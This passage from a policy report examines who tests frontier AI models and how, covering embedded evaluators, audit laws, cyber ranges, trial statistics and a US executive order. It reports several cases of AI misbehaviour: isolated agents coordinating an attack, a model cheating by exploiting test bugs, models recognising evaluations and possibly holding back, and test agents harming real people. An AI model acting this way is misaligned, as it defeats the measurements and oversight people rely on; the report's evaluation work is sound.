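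CAISI chairs the taskforce and obtains the models, and experts from the other agencies give feedback on the tests. MeriTalk lists the subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

This arrangement means the agencies don't each have to negotiate with every developer. It also lets CAISI use nuclear scientists and intelligence analysts without hiring them. But a developer that turns CAISI down also keeps its model from the other agencies.

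CAISI depends on private evaluators too. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed research agreements with METR, the research organisation RAND, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and several universities, among others. Such agreements can give CAISI access to benchmarks that their owners keep private, so a government test may include questions that a private organisation wrote.

### Private evaluators inside AI companies

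Private evaluators have had some of the deepest access described publicly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces. METR also saw non-public evidence about how the companies control their AI agents. Internal models like these are the hardest for regulators to reach.

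For the Hugging Face investigation, which covered a single incident, two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

METR was also open about what the team could not do:

- It could not query the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.
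- It could ask OpenAI for data but could not search the company's systems.
- It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the company's own investigation, which were outside the agreed scope.

The team also had too much to read because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR found several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had been deceptive. A regulator with the power to demand every transcript would still need a way to read them all.

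On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same promise. By late November, the two companies had announced the following arrangements.

| Company | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture | Examine safety practices as the first embedded evaluator |
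| Anthropic | METR, with six staff | Assess risks, incidents and company practices |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, with six staff for four months | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | Check the quality of tests that OpenAI runs after training |
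| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and correct training |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six staff have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, as a rule, the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture, though it says it will generally share this information when the stakes justify it.

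OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that short projects with limited staff contact are far from employee-level access. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the projects as a first phase and as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

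Even the METR team at Anthropic may be too small for its job, since its six people could spend most of their time just reading new documents. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades.

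None of these projects includes checking a declared compute figure. The restriction on architecture would also make such a check harder, because the design-based calculation requires the number of active parameters. Clubic reports that Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets. Embedded evaluators may therefore learn a lot about how a model behaves and still be unable to confirm that its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP.

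### Who pays and who can end the access

METR does not accept payment from developers for its assessments, but it does accept free use of their models. It estimates that the Hugging Face team used about $400,000 worth in six days. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. Smaller evaluators may find it harder to turn down a developer's money.

Anthropic pays Faculty directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also says its evaluators should be financially independent of it, which is hard to reconcile with this arrangement. Faculty may still do honest work, but an unfavorable report could put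 a valuable business relationship at risk.

The developer can usually end an evaluator's access or decline to renew it, whoever pays for the evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the wider problem that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

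METR acknowledged this pressure in its Hugging Face report. It said it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers can't easily detect this kind of influence because they see only the final text.

Employees who deal with evaluators can also come under pressure. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the company had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. If other employees now think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, embedded evaluators will learn less, whatever their contracts allow.

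### State laws on private auditors

A law can make private auditors less dependent on developers' goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 gives outside auditors a role in checking frontier developers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported the bill, as well as the laws in California and New York.

The version of California's AB 1405 that legislators debated in 2025 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. People could report auditors' misconduct to the same agency. This would help the state exclude bad auditors, but a register alone doesn't oblige any developer to hire an auditor.

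SB 813 would give developers a reason to seek an audit. Under the 2025 text, the state's Attorney General could approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certificate would give the developer some legal protection if someone sued over harm the model caused. However, developers could look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers that depend on their fees would have a reason to lower their standards. The Attorney General would have to monitor certifiers closely enough to notice if their standards fell.

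Official status alone would not give auditors the evidence they need. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that evaluations require data, logs and model access, which the frontier companies hold and protect. An audit law therefore needs to specify what a developer must show the auditor. If the law leaves this to a contract, the developer can limit what the auditor finds.

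### Who should do the testing

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses who is best placed to design tests. It points to the conflict of interest when companies assess their own models, and to the information and skills that different tests require. It describes four approaches, including government-led development and work with government contractors. It also notes that designing a test and running it can overlap. This matters for classified subjects, because a contractor that helps write the questions may need to see the classified information behind them.

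Supporters of government testing can point to other dangerous industries. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, and found that public bodies tended to be more involved when the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain and other people could get hurt. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. In radio equipment security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under public supervision. Frontier AI looks more like aviation on most of the four factors.

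Stein and colleagues describe how governments divide the work in other industries, but they acknowledge that they did not measure whether this division produces better audits. A government evaluator could also be understaffed or under political pressure, and if its tests are classified, few people can check its work. The NSA has an interest in cyber capabilities apart from its role in deciding which models count as dangerous.

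The case for private testing rests partly on evaluators' record of working inside several companies and publishing criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey used as evidence. METR has kept working with Anthropic since then, so evaluators do not always lose access after criticising a company publicly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) adds that outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a model.

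The best objection to private evaluators is that they depend on the companies they are supposed to check. Stein and colleagues cite auditing research that found quality suffers when auditors have conflicts of interest. METR can afford to refuse developers' money, but many other evaluators may not be able to, so its independence is less reassuring about the field as a whole. Each evaluator with access to valuable secrets also gives thieves another target. METR has reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

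Many proposals would divide the work between public and private evaluators. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of management and security, under public supervision. The Decoder reports that Amodei, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, instead wants qualified third parties to carry out mandatory tests and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

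Governments still need their own expertise when they divide testing with private evaluators. An agency that cannot run a test may also be unable to spot flaws in someone else's. If private firms did all the difficult testing, officials might lose the skills to question a report, or might take months to get a second opinion while the developer waited to release its model.

Stein and colleagues recommend giving public bodies a direct role in the tests that need the deepest access, but in late 2026 the evaluators with desks inside the developers' offices are private. Governments have kept the tests that depend on classified information. Neither group has a routine way to check a compute figure against a developer's full training records.

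Governments could change this without replacing the private evaluators. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise and funding the system with public money and industry fees. If a public authority chose the embedded evaluator and paid it from those funds, the developer could not dismiss it over an unwelcome finding. The authority could also require the evaluator to check the compute records. In Europe, the Commission could build on its existing power to appoint outside experts. In the United States, where CAISI relies on agreements, a compulsory system would need a new law.

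## Testing whether a model crosses a capability threshold

Laws and company policies describe capability thresholds in general terms. The EU AI Act refers to "high impact capabilities". OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers models that can independently develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (News, 2026). To test for such a capability, an evaluator has to turn the description into a task that a model can complete or fail.

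### Turning the threshold into a task

The UK AISI tests cyber skills at two levels. In capture-the-flag challenges, which mostly test one skill at a time, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Cyber ranges are simulated networks where the model has to link many steps into a complete attack.

One of these ranges, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The UK AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73 per cent of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve a year earlier.

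The model started with access to the range's network, which had planted weaknesses and no active defenders, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. If a legal threshold referred to well-defended networks, this test could not show that the model had crossed it.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. The range has stronger protections and no planted route to the target. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks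 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). On 1 December, it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

The two announcements came less than eight months apart. A law that named a particular test could be out of date before an authority had used it much, so it makes more sense for the law to give a general description and let evaluators update the task.

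### Fixing the pass mark and the scoring rule

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. It passed if the pass mark was one complete attack in ten attempts, but failed if it had to succeed in more than half of them. An evaluator that chose between these rules after seeing the results could decide the outcome, so it should record the rule, the number of attempts and the budget for each attempt before testing.

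The rule should also cover runs that go wrong for other reasons. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, but that an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Counting that run as a failure would make the score 11 of 12, which hardly matters here. But a single run could decide the result when a model is near the threshold.

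Cheating can make a much bigger difference. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested using the same agent software. The table compares the results under three scoring rules with a hypothetical legal threshold of 40 hours.

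| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Against a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

Leaving out the cheating attempts gave such a wide interval because it left no data for several of the long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

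The best scoring rule depends on the threshold. Stealing the expected answer doesn't show that a model can do weeks of software research, so METR's usual rule of counting this as a failure makes sense for a threshold based on that ability. For a cyber threshold, it would be a mistake to count breaking into the scoring system as simply a failure, because the model has demonstrated some of the skill the evaluator is looking for.

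### Checking which version is being tested

Developers keep changing a model until its release, and often afterwards. The UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10. AISI reported these results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, noting that a later version of the same model can change its estimates of frontier capabilities. An authority that had tested only the April version would have had an outdated estimate of the model's capabilities within weeks.

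For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacks the usual safeguards. This is a good arrangement because the evaluator can measure the model's underlying ability and also test the product that customers will use.

An evaluator that holds the weights can record their hash and compare it with the hash of the released model. Most evaluators of commercial models use an API and never hold the weights, so they have to rely on the developer's word that it released the model they tested. They could repeat a few of the tests after release, but the developer would again have to supply the model without safeguards. If the scores had changed by more than chance would explain, they could ask the developer what it had altered.

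### Getting the model to show what it can do

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators give the model instructions, tools, time and a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and keep working on a task. With enough access, they may also fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards.

The amount of text a model can process during a task has a large effect on its test results. The UK AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its narrow cyber tasks. Under this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When the institute removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time, so its earlier failures on that task were due to the limit rather than a lack of ability.

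The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, 40 times the 2.5 million limit, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it ran out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The 2.5 million limit would have stopped that run about 3 per cent of the way through.

The institute knows that testing with its lower limit understates what models can do. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models would succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, but an authority that wants to know whether a model can cross a threshold should give the model as much time and as many tools as a serious attacker would.

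Scaffolds and instructions also affect scores. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, tended to be lower than other evaluators' scores for the same models. CAISI thought the likely reason was differences in instructions, scaffolding and token budgets (CAISI). Two competent evaluators using the same questions can therefore put the same model on different sides of a pass mark.

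### Running the test

The test environment can make a task easier or harder than intended. In Zero Energy, a mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. They still had no passwords, but they did not have to break into the outer computers first. The institute plans to fix this and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

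Other settings made the network easier to attack. The institute had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI team responded to alerts. The models also had the narrow goal of recovering one administrator's password hash.

Evaluators also have to keep the models they test under control. The UK AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In August, it reported that agents had used this access to act against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, it had resumed most testing with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

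The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access. This protects the public, but an attacker could let the model look up documentation or download tools. The two Astra models succeeded without this help. If they had failed, nobody could have ruled out the lack of internet access as the reason.

### Comparing the model with people

A model's score of 50 per cent on a biology test is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on it. In the UK AISI's question sets, human experts scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. AISI describes these experts as people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, such as at least four years in biosecurity policy. Working virologists might have scored higher, which would make the models look less impressive.

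The institute judges models' performance on cyber tasks against the time an expert would take. It had timed people on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few people had tried those. The estimates are therefore weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

The 20-hour human completion time for The Last Ones is also an estimate, so a pass mark based on it would include any error in that estimate. An authority could avoid this by requiring the model to complete the attack and using the human time only to explain how hard the task is.

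### What ten attempts can show

AI models don't behave identically each time, so evaluators run the same test repeatedly and estimate the success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n attempts succeed. A 95 per cent interval contains the values of the success rate p that fit reasonably well with the result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from about 7 per cent to about 65 per cent. If p were below the lower end, the chance of three or more successes would be under 2.5 per cent, and if p were above the upper end, the chance of three or fewer would also be under 2.5 per cent.

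| Model and range | Successes | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100 per cent |

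The April result proves that Mythos Preview can complete the attack, since one genuine success is enough. It also makes a success rate of 1 or 2 per cent very unlikely. But neither the April result nor the May result shows whether the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts. If a law set the threshold at a 50 per cent success rate, both versions would need more testing.

The two intervals overlap a great deal. If both versions had the same success rate of 45 per cent, a gap of at least three successes between them would occur by chance about 26 per cent of the time. The runs on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case, because the April version had not solved that range. To have a good chance of telling a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one on a single range, the institute would need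 more than 40 attempts with each version.

It takes even more attempts to show that a model almost never succeeds. Suppose an authority wants to rule out a success rate of 5 per cent or more. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time fails the other 95 per cent, so the chance of n failures in a row is 0.95^n. After ten failures this is still about 60 per cent, which means that ten failures prove very little. It drops below 5 per cent only at the 59th failure:

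0.95^58 ≈ 0.051
0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

The authority needs to see a model fail 59 times in a row to rule out a 5 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, and 299 times in a row to rule out a 1 per cent rate.

This matters because an attacker can try more than once. With a 5 per cent chance each time, 59 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, although a real target might notice the earlier attempts. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 59 runs would cost about $9,900. An evaluator could afford that too, if it had access to the model for long enough.

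### Why a pass proves more than a failure

When a model completes an attack, the evaluator has to read the transcript to check that the model did not cheat or benefit from a mistake in the set-up. If it did neither, the test shows that the model can complete the attack in those conditions, and a better prompt or bigger budget could not reverse that result.

A failure is harder to interpret, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. Fifty-nine failures rule out a 5 per cent success rate only for the set-up tested, not for one with a better scaffold, more tokens or help from a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the UK AISI notes that each of these changes could improve a model's results. It describes the Astra results as a minimum for the same reason, even though both models had already solved the range.

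Short access makes weak elicitation more likely. According to Diario TI, the UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. At the median time of 15.4 hours, 12 consecutive runs would take about 185 hours, almost twice as long as those four days, so the institute must have run several at once. Four days was enough for a model that succeeded immediately, but it would leave little time to find out why a model had failed, improve the set-up and try again.

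Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and warned that if future models showed fewer signs of misbehaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a standard test before release can't settle whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports a similar caution from Fangcun AI, a Beijing-based safety group, which found that a DeepSeek model often seemed to know it was being evaluated.

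Both warnings mainly concern how a model tends to behave, but they also matter for capability tests. If a model holds back during a test, its score will understate what it can do, and repeating the test may produce the same low score. It's unclear how often this happens in tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators should at least report signs that the model recognised the test, so that others can decide how much weight to give a low score.

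### Testing with and without the developer's help

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the agent software and answers to questions about risk. Such help makes an evaluator less likely to underestimate a model because of a poor setup. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR also told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

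CAISI can test an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, without the developer's help. In April, it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on rented chips using the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak.

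That choice matters because CAISI has a political role. The US administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek models, which used 19 benchmarks, and its announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" (CAISI). An evaluator whose minister wants a particular result is more credible if it commits to a method beforehand.

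According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI included two benchmarks whose questions were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. V4 Pro did worse than the leading American models on both, and on a set of 285 hacking challenges.

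CAISI combined the benchmarks by giving each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The gap between the two scores determines the model's chance of success on the task, and every 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 28. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's expected success rate is about 93 per cent.

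The narrow margin doesn't cover errors in elicitation. Reproducing a score on science questions shows that the model was running properly, but not that CAISI's standard scaffold brought out its best performance in hacking or programming. DeepSeek might have known a better way to set up the agent. CAISI's results can fairly be read as a lower bound on V4 Pro's capabilities.

Refusals are a smaller problem with these models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. An outsider who tests a closed American model through its public interface is much more likely to measure its safeguards instead of its capabilities.

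In July, two government institutes, the UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2 per cent on a benchmark of 41 tasks that involve exploiting software weaknesses, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards off.

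Yet Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 45 per cent for its success rate. If a threshold required a model to complete the attack at least once, Kimi K3 would have crossed it three months after Mythos Preview, despite scoring much lower on the other test. If the evaluators had run only five attempts, they could easily have seen no completed attack.

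The main drawback of testing a model without the developer's help is that the evaluator usually has to wait until the public can use it. Nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. CAISI's tests of Chinese models can show the US government what is already available, but they can't trigger safeguards before release.

### From test scores to real-world harm

A model that passes a test may still be of limited use to a real attacker. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to read too much into a score, but the public version of a model has safeguards, so the lack of a catastrophe doesn't prove that the underlying model is harmless.

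Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network behind the Zero Energy results may be more secure than many real ones. He also said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

In biology, the gap between a test score and real-world ability can be wider because someone has to do the laboratory work. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from using a model "uplift". The best way to measure it is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare their results.

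*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience do biology work. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, and the people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

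The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Leading models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks for planning experiments and solving laboratory problems, so an authority that relied on those scores could have expected a much larger effect.

The participants' records suggest some reasons. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants may also have been poor at getting useful answers from the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, but people who used the models more did not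 do noticeably better.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have had no effect or a slightly harmful one, but a large benefit is unlikely.

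These results apply to novices using models from mid-2025. Newer models may give better instructions, and a trained biologist could spot mistakes that a novice would miss. A model could make little difference to a novice and still save an expert months of work, so a threshold for biological capability should specify whose ability the model must increase.

A trial like this is also too slow for most decisions about release. The trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results came out six months later, while the early-access window in Executive Order 14409 lasts at most 30 days. An authority can run benchmarks in that window, but it will usually have to rely on trials of older models for evidence of real-world uplift.

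## The classified threshold in the United States

Under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the Director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The UK AISI, by contrast, publishes descriptions of its equivalent tests, known as cyber ranges, and the scores of many models it tests.

### What section 3 sets up

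The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to build the process. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and Commerce disagreed about who should test models.

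The table follows the order's text in the Federal Register.

| Step | What the order provides | What remains secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold | The test and the threshold |
| Determination | The Director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and others | The standard of proof; developers and researchers see assessments only "as appropriate" |
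| Enquiry | A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing is covered | How long an answer takes |
| Government access | A developer may give access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners" | When the 30 days start, and what happens if testers find a problem |
| Choice of partners | The developer and the government select the partners together | Who qualifies |
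| No licensing | Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | How agencies will use their other powers |

The 30 days come before the first release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, though some press reports describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March. The public might get it weeks after the partners do, since the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts.

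A developer can ask whether an unfinished model meets the threshold, but more training may change the answer. Within weeks, the UK AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was more capable than an earlier one. It is unclear whether a determination about one checkpoint would apply to the next.

The clause against licensing limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, including export control law. It also rules out any right a company could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't rely on the order to sue if a review lasted more than 30 days.

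Developers can refuse to take part, but the NSA can still label their models, as Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). If a developer refused access, the NSA would probably have to wait for the model's release. The order attaches no duty to the label, so the label's effect depends on how other agencies use it.

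### The June restrictions on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5, which can find security flaws in software. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, including those in the United States and the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic responded by turning off both models for all customers.

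The department used its export control powers, not the executive order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the classified testing process could not have been running yet.

A US official confirmed that the directive existed, but most public information about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Brennan Center says another company had apparently tipped off the department. As far as is publicly known, the government released no test results.

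Anthropic's account suggests that the dispute was more about safeguards than capability. A benchmark can show that a model can find software flaws, but not how easily a customer can get it to do so with safeguards on. Even if the NSA's benchmark had been ready, it might not have settled whether Fable 5 was safe to sell.

Anthropic said the order might have resulted from a "misunderstanding". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)).

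Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, a few days after allowing a partial return of Mythos 5 (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

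### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly. On 26 June, it instead announced a preview for a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. Altman called the delay "bad news". OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and it told them which partners were taking part.

These statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). They are good evidence that the government asked for the delay, because they come from the company that received the request. But they don't show what officials had found in the model or whether it would have counted as covered.

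On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. The preview had lasted 13 days, which was shorter than the order's 30-day window, but that limit doesn't strictly apply because trusted partners already had the model.

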